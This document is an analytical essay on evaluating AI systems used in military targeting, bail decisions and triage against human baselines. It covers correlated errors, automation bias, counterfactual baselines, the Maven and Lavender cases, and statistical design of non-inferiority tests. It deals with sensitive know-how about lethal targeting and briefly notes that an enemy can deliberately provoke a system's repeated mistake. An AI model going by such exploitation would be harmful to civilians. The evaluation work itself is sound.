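The first model has the same overall error rate as the analysts, and the updated model has a lower one, yet members of the minority are more than five times as likely to be wrongly marked by either model. The overall rate hides this because nine-tenths of the people it covers belong to the majority. Reporting each group's error rate separately reveals the problem only if the evaluator thinks of the right groups, which might be defined by clothing or type of vehicle instead of ethnicity.

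Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that training data with too little variety could lead a system to single out members of an ethnic group or treat all civilian men as fighters. A system might also treat every ambulance as a target after fighters misused one. These risks are plausible, but the article doesn't measure how often they occur. Human prejudice can concentrate errors on the same groups, so a fair comparison needs error rates for each group under human decision-makers as well as under AI.

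Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group will lose out. They mainly discuss hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of applicants unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that a group suffered. If none did, a shared algorithm could not shut out an entire group, but a mixture of algorithms still could by chance. The argument applies fairly well to triage when the number of intensive-care beds is fixed, but less well to targeting, because there is no fixed number of people an army will attack.

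### When shared errors are worse and when they are better

If every mistake does the same harm, correlation doesn't change the expected total harm. Over 20 days, 20 mistakes a day and the foggy-day pattern both add up to 400 mistakes. Correlation increases the expected harm when mistakes do more harm by happening together. A hospital with 30 spare beds can absorb 20 over-triaged patients a day, but 153 in one day would take beds from people who urgently need them.

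A cluster of mistakes is also easier to notice than mistakes spread evenly over time. If supervisors stopped the system after 40 mistakes on the foggy day, the total over 20 days would fall from 400 to 287. If nobody noticed and the fog lasted three days, the total would rise to 680. CNAS uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. That harm depends on how dangerous the system's task is and how long the correction takes.

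Waymo's driverless cars are a non-lethal example of an error that was corrected quickly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in autumn 2025 sometimes made the cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The flaw affected all 3,067 vehicles. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo had updated every vehicle by 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations but caused no collisions. Changing the habits of 3,067 human drivers in eight weeks would have been much harder.

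The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case in January 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

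Waymo could correct the flaw quickly because it monitored its cars and could update all of them. Armies often learn about mistaken strikes late or never, and an update can't reverse the deaths. An enemy who discovers a repeated mistake can also provoke it deliberately. Defense One (2015) notes that after a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators could disable it because they were beside it. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon out of reach might keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. Small Wars Journal adds that the 2003 failure was in a single battery, whereas a faulty AI model would fail everywhere the army used it. Switching it off everywhere could leave the army badly exposed during a battle.

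A single fix is still valuable when investigators can find the fault. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. By contrast, Uhl points out that the harshest judge in a court may not know they are the harshest, because each judge assumes the others sentence similarly.

Using several models could limit shared failures, but each buyer has a reason to choose the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave them worse off as a group. One remedy is to combine several models into a single system. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, averaging independent estimates into one shared ranking chose the best candidates. Separate algorithms came a close second,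 and a single ordinary algorithm came last.

Using different models can raise or lower the risk to civilians, depending on how an army combines them. Suppose each model wrongly marks 2% of civilians as targets, and a civilian passes five units, any of which may attack if its own model marks him. If the units all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, his risk is 2%. If they use five models with independent errors, his risk is almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). If an attack instead requires two models to mark him, independent errors reduce the risk to 0.04%. But with an error consistency of 0.79, as in the most similar pair of networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, the risk would be 1.6%, so the second model would prevent only about a fifth of the mistakes.

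## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened in the same situation if nobody had used the AI. It can differ from every human error rate described so far, because AI can change how carefully people check their work, how many decisions they make and whether they act at all.

Nobody can observe this baseline for a single case, because once an analyst has seen the software's label, there is no way to learn what that analyst would have decided without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that an evaluator can run software on old cases to find out what it would have recommended, but can't rerun a person's past decision.

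The consequences can be missing too. When a judge detains a defendant, for example, evaluators can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. They therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the AI from groups of similar cases. The most reliable way is to choose at random which cases people decide with the AI's help and which they decide without it.

### Four options to compare

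An army considering AI for targeting has at least four options. Its people can work alone, work with better conventional tools (such as sharper cameras or an up-to-date list of schools and hospitals), work with AI, or not attack. Suppose the army wants to destroy weapons depots over the course of a month.

| Option (invented figures) | Strikes | Mistaken strikes | Share mistaken | Depots destroyed |
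|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| People with better conventional tools | 120 | 6 | 5% | 114 |
| People with AI | 300 | 15 | 5% | 285 |
| No strikes | 0 | 0 | | 0 |

AI halves the share of strikes that are mistaken compared with people using their old equipment, but it increases the number of mistaken strikes by half. It destroys far more depots than people using better conventional tools, but its share of mistaken strikes is no lower than theirs. A manufacturer that tested its product only against people with their old equipment could claim credit for an improvement that a better camera would also have brought.

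Evaluators can easily overlook the option of not attacking, because they usually start from a list of attacks that took place. In the Barisha raid that Shabibi describes, human observers had not spotted the vehicle, so the likely alternative to an attack prompted by AI was no attack. The equivalent of not attacking is treating patients in the order they arrive in triage, and releasing the defendant without conditions in bail decisions.

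Doing nothing can also lead to deaths. In the example, 285 depots that the army could have destroyed with AI would remain, and the enemy may use the weapons in them to kill soldiers or civilians. Estimating those deaths requires guessing the enemy's plans, which makes this option the hardest of the four to assess.

### Why the AI's own error rate is not enough

For a decision-support system, the relevant error rate is that of the person and the software together, which is one reason why Bo would rather study teams than compare people with machines. Suppose the software chooses between two labels and is wrong in a fraction e of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction c of its mistakes but also overturns a fraction o of its correct answers. The team's error rate is:

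e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The target-recognition system from the earlier examples is wrong in 3% of cases, and ordinary analysts working alone are wrong in 5%. Analysts using the system can do better or worse than either does alone.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | System's mistakes corrected | Correct labels overturned | Team's mistakes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 30 |
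| Careful | 50% | 1% | 25 |
| Rushed | 10% | 2% | 46 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 5% | 64 |

The suspicious reviewer catches as many of the system's mistakes as the careful one, but the team makes more than twice as many mistakes as the system would alone. Because 970 of the system's 1,000 labels are correct, overturning even a small share of them adds many mistakes. A reviewer who catches half the system's mistakes improves on it only if they overturn fewer than about 1.5% of the correct labels.

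Improving the software can make the human-machine team less accurate. Suppose an older system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a wary reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes without overturning any correct outputs, leaving 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If engineers reduce the system's error rate to 3% and the reviewer then stops checking, 30 mistakes remain. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that people tend to trust a machine more, and monitor it less, when it has been reliable.

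Coco also summarises aviation research in which people with a machine's help did better than people without it when the machine worked, but worse when it made a mistake, even though they were free to ignore it. Operators can act on a false alarm, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. In March 2003 a Patriot system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Twenty years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. These two cases don't show how often operators trust a false alarm and how often they reject it.

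People's accuracy can depend on whether they see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments with a simulated legal task. When the AI's advice was wrong, people judged more accurately if they made their judgments before seeing it. When the advice was right, seeing it first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, larger experiment. An evaluation that reports only the AI's accuracy would miss this effect, because the AI is the same in both arrangements.

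### An experiment with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future military officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took an online test in which they had to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, all 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

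Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues told them that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers varied all this at random, along with whether the advice was right.

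The main comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Response to the AI's advice | Public (1,592 trials) | Cadets (516 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the first row are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was thoroughly tested, while the public responded much the same either way.

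Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. That interpretation is doubtful because the 516 trials seem to include ones in which a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's. Their number is close to the total number of times the cadets would have received AI advice in the five easier rounds (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519). If matching answers were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

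The cadets may have followed bad advice less often because of their training or because they were more skilled at the task. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes the skill explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

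The experiment is good evidence that groups of people differ in how they use the same AI, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a result from the public will hold for soldiers. It doesn't show whether AI made the cadets more accurate overall. The AI's advice was also wrong far more often than a usable system's would be, and a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake is unlike the work of a targeting cell in the sixth week of a war. GZERO Media (2026) recounts the journalist Katrina Manson's description of an army targeter who was at first sceptical of the Maven system but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had chosen the targets.

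Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. But although the ship's Aegis system recorded the flight accurately, it did not identify the aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

### A randomised study of a judge's bail decisions

The best evidence on how recommendations affect professionals' decisions comes from bail decisions, where mistakes are rarely lethal. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court or to demand a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, rates how likely the defendant is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

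In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. The two groups of defendants should therefore be alike on average, so any difference in the judge's decisions between the groups is probably an effect of the assessment.

| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
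|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about three-quarters of cases when the judge had seen it and in 70% when the judge had not, so the assessment increased agreement by less than 6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, an evaluator could easily have mistaken agreement that would have occurred anyway for automation bias.

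Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody knows how the defendants who had to pay bail would have behaved if the judge had simply released them. Randomisation offers a way around this. Count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misses court, and demanding bail from someone who would have returned anyway. Let a be the share of all defendants whom the judge releases and who miss court, b the share who must pay bail, and p the unknown share who would miss court if the judge released everyone. Then p − a is the share who must pay bail and would have missed court, so the share who must pay needlessly is b − (p − a). Adding the two kinds of mistake gives:

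error rate = a + b − (p − a) = 2a + b − p

Because chance formed the two groups, p should be about the same in both and disappears when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

change in error rate = 2 × (change in a) + (change in b)

In an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group, the judge working alone demands bail from 250, and 120 of the others miss court. With the assessment, the judge demands bail from 260, and 110 of the others miss court. The change in the number of mistakes is 2 × (110 − 120) + (260 − 250) = −10, so the judge makes 10 fewer mistakes with the assessment. An evaluator can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group. The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the assessment, since knowing might change how they behave.

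Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also estimated that the assessment alone would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge did better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court. For violent crime, the judge did better even if a needless demand is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits one. At lower weights the results were inconclusive, and the assessment did not clearly do better at any weight they tested. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, but it is now several generations old.

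These interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial and came from one county. The lack of a significant effect does not prove that the assessment had none. Dane County acted before the full results were available. In January 2020, after two and a half years of randomisation, it began providing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary of the final report, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later.

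Other research on courts is broadly consistent with the trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of risk tools and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. By contrast, an algorithm simulated by Kleinberg and colleagues cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. One reason for the difference is that the simulated algorithm's decisions were final, whereas real judges often override a tool's advice. In Virginia, one tool's influence on judges declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming dependent on it.

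Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they overrode. These judges seemed to consider useful details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, even though having such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. The same software could therefore improve one judge's decisions and leave another's unchanged or worse.

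### Error rates and total errors

In the weapons depot example, AI lowered the error rate but increased the total number of mistakes. If the number of strikes triples, the error rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total the same.

Maven has increased capacity by more than that. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If strikes rose in proportion, the error rate would have to fall by 80% to keep mistakes from increasing. But strikes need not rise in proportion. In the war with Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day, far below that capacity. Aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions limit the number of strikes, and people can reject targets the software has processed.

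The average error rate can also hide a difference between the strikes an army would have made anyway and those the AI adds. Suppose the 15 mistakes in the example are split as follows.

| Invented figures | Strikes | Mistakes without AI | Mistakes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes the army would have made anyway | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Additional strikes that AI makes possible | 200 | 0 | 13 |

AI prevents eight mistakes in the first 100 strikes, where the baseline is people working alone, but adds 13 in the other 200, where the baseline is no attack. An army could prevent the eight without adding the 13 by using AI only to check strikes it had already planned, which would leave two mistakes. Whether the additional strikes are worth 13 mistakes depends on what they achieve, such as ending the war sooner, which no error rate can measure.

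The comparison needs both the rate and the total, because the rate better measures how careful an army is with each decision, while the total is closer to what matters to the people living under the strikes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Recorded civilian deaths from alleged US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, both in total and per strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of US strikes there that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, cites Manson in dating Maven's arrival at a base used by US special forces to December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after it (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

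Deaths per strike therefore rose from 0.39 to 0.52. The table shows the recorded figures and two hypothetical cases, each with only one change.

| | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before Maven | 64 | 0.39 | 25 |
| If only the number of strikes had changed | 153 | 0.39 | 60 |
| If only deaths per strike had changed | 64 | 0.52 | 33 |
| Two years after Maven | 153 | 0.52 | 79 |

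At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher rate. The split depends on which change is counted first; if it is the higher rate, the rate accounts for 8 deaths and the number of strikes for 46. The two splits differ by about 11 deaths, which occurred only because both the rate and the number of strikes rose. Either way, the number of strikes accounts for most of the increase.

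The higher rate seems to come from a larger share of strikes harming civilians, rather than from more deaths in each harmful strike. Civilians were reportedly killed or injured in about 1 in 7 strikes before Maven (roughly 9 strikes) and more than 1 in 5 afterwards (at least 31). Those strikes killed an average of about 2.7 civilians each before Maven and at most about 2.6 after. With so few harmful strikes in the first period, though, the increase in their share could easily have arisen by chance.

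These figures do not show that AI caused either increase, because the rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The designation removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules alone could explain both more strikes and more harm per strike.

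The timing also suggests that something other than Maven was increasing the number of strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Most of that first year had passed before Maven arrived. The looser rules were also in force for about nine of the 24 months that count as "before", so that period doesn't only reflect how US forces behaved under the old rules.

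The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven might explain a lot of the increase if it contributed to all 153 strikes, but it could not explain most of it if it contributed to only ten. The early software was certainly weak. Manson reports that the first Maven models sometimes detected less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. But developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have done better there.

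Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who claim it did, and Palantir, which supplies the present system, still describes its technology as critical to protecting civilians. But we can't tell from the same figures whether Maven made things worse. Without it, US forces might have killed fewer civilians, or they might have carried out just as many strikes under the looser rules with less information. To find out, we would need records of which strikes used the software, or a comparison with a similar conflict where the rules changed but Maven was absent.

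Such records are becoming scarcer. The US command for Africa stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although by 3 December 2026 it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). Outside monitors can still count the strikes the command announces, but they have less information to check their own counts of the dead against.

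### Lavender in Gaza

The most widely discussed claims about AI targeting errors concern Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army began relying on the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

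The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the account of checks lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

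If the reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The 10% rate also isn't the chance that the system would mark a given civilian, since 3,700 people would be less than 0.2% of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, and an army could quote the smaller one to make the system look almost perfect.

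No comparable figure exists for officers choosing targets by hand, so we can't tell from the 10% error rate whether Lavender was more accurate than they were. Even if it was, it may have led to more mistakes by marking more people. Abraham's sources said that the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders, whom officers investigated one at a time. Suppose officers working that way had listed 1,000 people with a 20% error rate, twice Lavender's. They would have wrongly marked 200 people, compared with Lavender's 3,700. Without Lavender, most of the people on its list would probably not have been marked at all.

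The length of the checks affects how much human review could have added. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A check that only confirms the target's sex can catch only women who were wrongly marked. If women made up a fifth of the people wrongly marked, removing them would reduce the error rate from 10% to about 8%, and 2,960 men would still be on the list by mistake. An independent examination of the kind the military described could catch many more mistakes.

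If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders set the confidence threshold, the error rate was partly the commanders' choice. A stricter threshold would have produced a shorter list with a smaller share of mistakes. Officers without the software might also have accepted weaker evidence than before, since the army had decided to pursue many more people. The counterfactual baseline for Lavender is therefore how many people officers would have wrongly marked during the war under the same orders but without the software, not how they chose targets before the war.

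## How to design a comparison that can support a decision

Most published comparisons between AI and people would be a poor model for an army deciding whether to adopt targeting software. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines, then reviewed 115 existing baselines against a checklist of these recommendations. In a summary for general readers, they write that most of the comparisons they examined aren't very trustworthy. Many tested too few people, and others in effect gave people and AI different tasks.

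In a separate audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of AI's ability to answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers therefore can't check whether the studies were careful.

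Suppose an army wants to compare its analysts with a target-recognition system like the one in the earlier examples.

### Choosing the people and the images

The evaluator first defines the population that the result should describe. If the software would go to a brigade's night shift, the population is the analysts who work that shift, not instructors from the intelligence school. Job titles are a poor guide to skill at a particular task. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026), intelligence analysts told real images from AI-generated ones with 72% accuracy, about the same as members of the public in earlier research. Thirty minutes of training raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. An army that plans to train its analysts to use new software should therefore also offer training to the analysts in the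 comparison group.

The evaluator then draws a sample from that population. Commanders may send whoever is free, or their best people, so the evaluator should pick names at random from the roster. The sample also has to be large enough. In the earlier example of ten analysts, eight were each wrong in 2% of cases and two were each wrong in 17%, for an average of 5%. An evaluator who tests three of them at random will get one of these results, apart from chance variation in the images.

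| Weaker analysts among the three (invented figures) | Chance | Measured human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 2% |
| One | 47% | 7% |
| Both | 7% | 12% |

None of these results is close to 5%. A system with a 3% error rate would do worse than the humans in almost half of such studies and better in the rest. Some studies use even fewer people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim of better-than-human image recognition that relied on a single human annotator. The paper also advises against testing members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task.

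Evaluators should also sample images that match the places, seasons and sensors the army expects to work with, including realistic shares of fog and decoys. A US Department of Defense testing manual (DoD, 2024) requires an independent set of test images or other data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Some bias is hard to avoid, because evaluators can score only images whose correct answer somebody has established, and the ones they discard are probably the hardest. They should at least report how many they discarded.

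### Matching information, tools, time and incentives

Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions matter by asking 120 people to answer questions about 960 images. People were right 67% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people with unlimited time.

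Inadequate tools can lower human scores even when time is unlimited. On one test of finding small details in large images, people averaged 61%, compared with a published human score of 99%. The two tests used different formats and sets of images, but Kang and colleagues also suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom in on such images. Physicians scored higher on difficult diagnoses when they could use references. In a targeting study, an analyst who normally zooms, replays the video and asks a colleague should be able to do all three.

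Whether both sides should have identical information depends on the question. Cowley and colleagues wanted to compare how well people and an algorithm learn from a single example, so they used computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before, which stopped people from relying on past experience. An army choosing software should instead give each side whatever information it would have in service, because an analyst's knowledge of what local farmers carry is part of what the software would replace.

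Time limits can favour either side. *MedConceal* (2026) tested clinicians and AI systems on drawing out concerns that patients keep hidden. The clinicians did better on some measures than AI systems given eight turns of conversation, but had no reliable advantage on any measure over systems given more turns. If the software could analyse a whole day of video in actual use, a test with a ten-second limit would underestimate its performance.

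Evaluators can easily overlook how incentives affect analysts' performance. Analysts paid a fixed sum per image will hurry, and those who suspect they will lose their jobs because of the test may try unusually hard. In service, analysts may expect more blame for missing a fighter than for marking a civilian as one. The evaluator should tell them how much each mistake counts in the test and set the software's threshold using the same weights. A small pilot study can reveal confusing instructions or a faulty display before the real test.

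### Fixing the scoring in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the evaluator should write down which mistakes count, how to treat an answer of "unsure", which participants to exclude, and what result would justify adopting the system. If the software leaves the hardest 10% of images unlabeled while analysts must label every image, its error rate will look better than it is.

Choosing the analysts and scoring method after seeing the results makes it easy to find a favourable comparison. Suppose the system is just bad enough that it should fail, but has a 5% chance of passing each comparison by luck. Four groups of analysts and five ways of scoring give 20 possible comparisons. If these were independent, the system would have a 64% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Comparisons that share data are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

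### What no errors in 300 trials shows

A manufacturer may report that its system made no mistakes in 300 trials. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, it is about 5%, so a system that is wrong once in 100 cases would still get a perfect score in about one test in 20. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for side effects that no patient in a trial had, gives nearly the same answer:

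upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

With no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. That result doesn't rule out 130 mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the one against Iran. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 images are ten frames from each of 30 videos, and the system is always right or wrong about a whole video, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

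### Working out a non-inferiority test

Finding no statistically significant difference between two error rates doesn't show that the AI is as good as people, though evaluators often conclude that it does. If analysts make 3 mistakes on 300 images and the system makes 6 on another 300, the difference is not significant, but the system could still be more than two percentage points worse.

A non-inferiority test asks whether one option is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) uses one to compare AI agents with top human performers at working out what unfamiliar software does. In a targeting study, the system passes if the upper bound on its error rate minus the analysts' is below the margin. The number of images each side needs is approximately:

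n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)] ÷ (m − (a − h))²

Here h is the analysts' expected error rate, a is the system's and m is the margin. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of passing a system that is worse by exactly the margin. The value z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of passing a system that performs as expected. For a one-sided significance level of 5%, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

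Suppose both sides are wrong 1% of the time and the margin is half a percentage point. Then:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0099 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,900

The analysts and the system would each make about 49 mistakes. If the analysts made exactly 49, the system would pass with up to 56. A slightly different method can give a larger sample size. For a medical trial with 90% survival in both groups and a five-point margin, the sample-size program *artbin* gives 457 patients per group, while this formula gives 445.

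The number of images depends heavily on how good the system really is.

| System's true error rate (analysts 1%, margin 0.5 points) | Images needed per side |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,250 |
| 1.0% | 4,900 |
| 1.2% | 15,000 |

The required sample size also depends on the margin. Halving the margin to a quarter of a percentage point would raise the sample size from 4,900 to about 19,600, so evaluators may be tempted to choose a wide one. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the median margin among trials that used a difference in percentages was 8 points. If analysts are wrong 1% of the time, a margin that wide could lead evaluators to accept a system that is wrong more than 8% of the time. Even a margin of half a point would allow up to 65 additional mistakes in 13,000 strikes.

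*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters, and that researchers can find it by asking expert clinicians and patients. In targeting, the equivalent of patients would be civilians who live near possible targets. An army can't easily ask them, but it could ask humanitarian organisations that work with them.

The formula assumes that all decisions are independent, which is rarely true of people. Suppose the ten analysts with an average error rate of 5% are a random sample from a large force with the same mix of skills, and each labels 490 images. Because an analyst's mistakes share a cause, their 4,900 labels estimate the force's error rate about as precisely as 130 independent labels would. If the same 4,900 labels were divided among 40 analysts, they would be equivalent to about 480 independent labels. Recruiting more analysts therefore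 helps much more than giving each one more images. But Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, say that evaluators can get tens of participants at best for most systems. A test that small may be unable to establish a margin of half a percentage point for a whole force, and the evaluator should report that limitation.

### Scoring people and AI on the same images

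In a paired design, people and the AI label the same images. If both sides are equally accurate, the number of images needed is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of images that exactly one side gets wrong. Images that both sides get wrong don't affect the difference in error rates, so the more their mistakes overlap, the fewer images the evaluator needs.

| Design (1% error rates, margin 0.5 points) | Different images needed |
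|---|---|
| Separate images for each side | 9,800 |
| Same images, independent errors | 4,900 |
| Same images, error consistency 0.07 (a person and a network) | 4,550 |
| Same images, error consistency 0.33 (two people) | 3,300 |
| Same images, half of each side's errors shared | 2,500 |

If the overlap in errors is as small as Geirhos and colleagues found between a person and a network, pairing reduces the number of images needed mainly because each image is used twice. Pairing also prevents one side from getting easier images by chance.

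Pairing doesn't make small subgroups informative. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) plans a paired comparison of two models on about 500 interactions, spread over 27 combinations of conditions. That leaves about 18 interactions per combination, too few to draw a reliable conclusion about any one of them. An army that wants to know whether its system is safe in fog has to plan from the start to include enough foggy images.

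### Why laboratory results may not carry over to combat

Even a well-designed test differs from combat. Participants know no one will die, and they usually know someone is watching them. Targets are often far more common in a test than in real operations, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. An evaluator who fills half the test with military vehicles to save time may therefore make analysts look more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

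Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a model with acceptable benchmark results may behave very differently in a targeting operation that produces thousands of outputs and leaves people seconds to judge each one. It recommends testing the model together with its data, displays, operators, command structure and pace of work. CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations.

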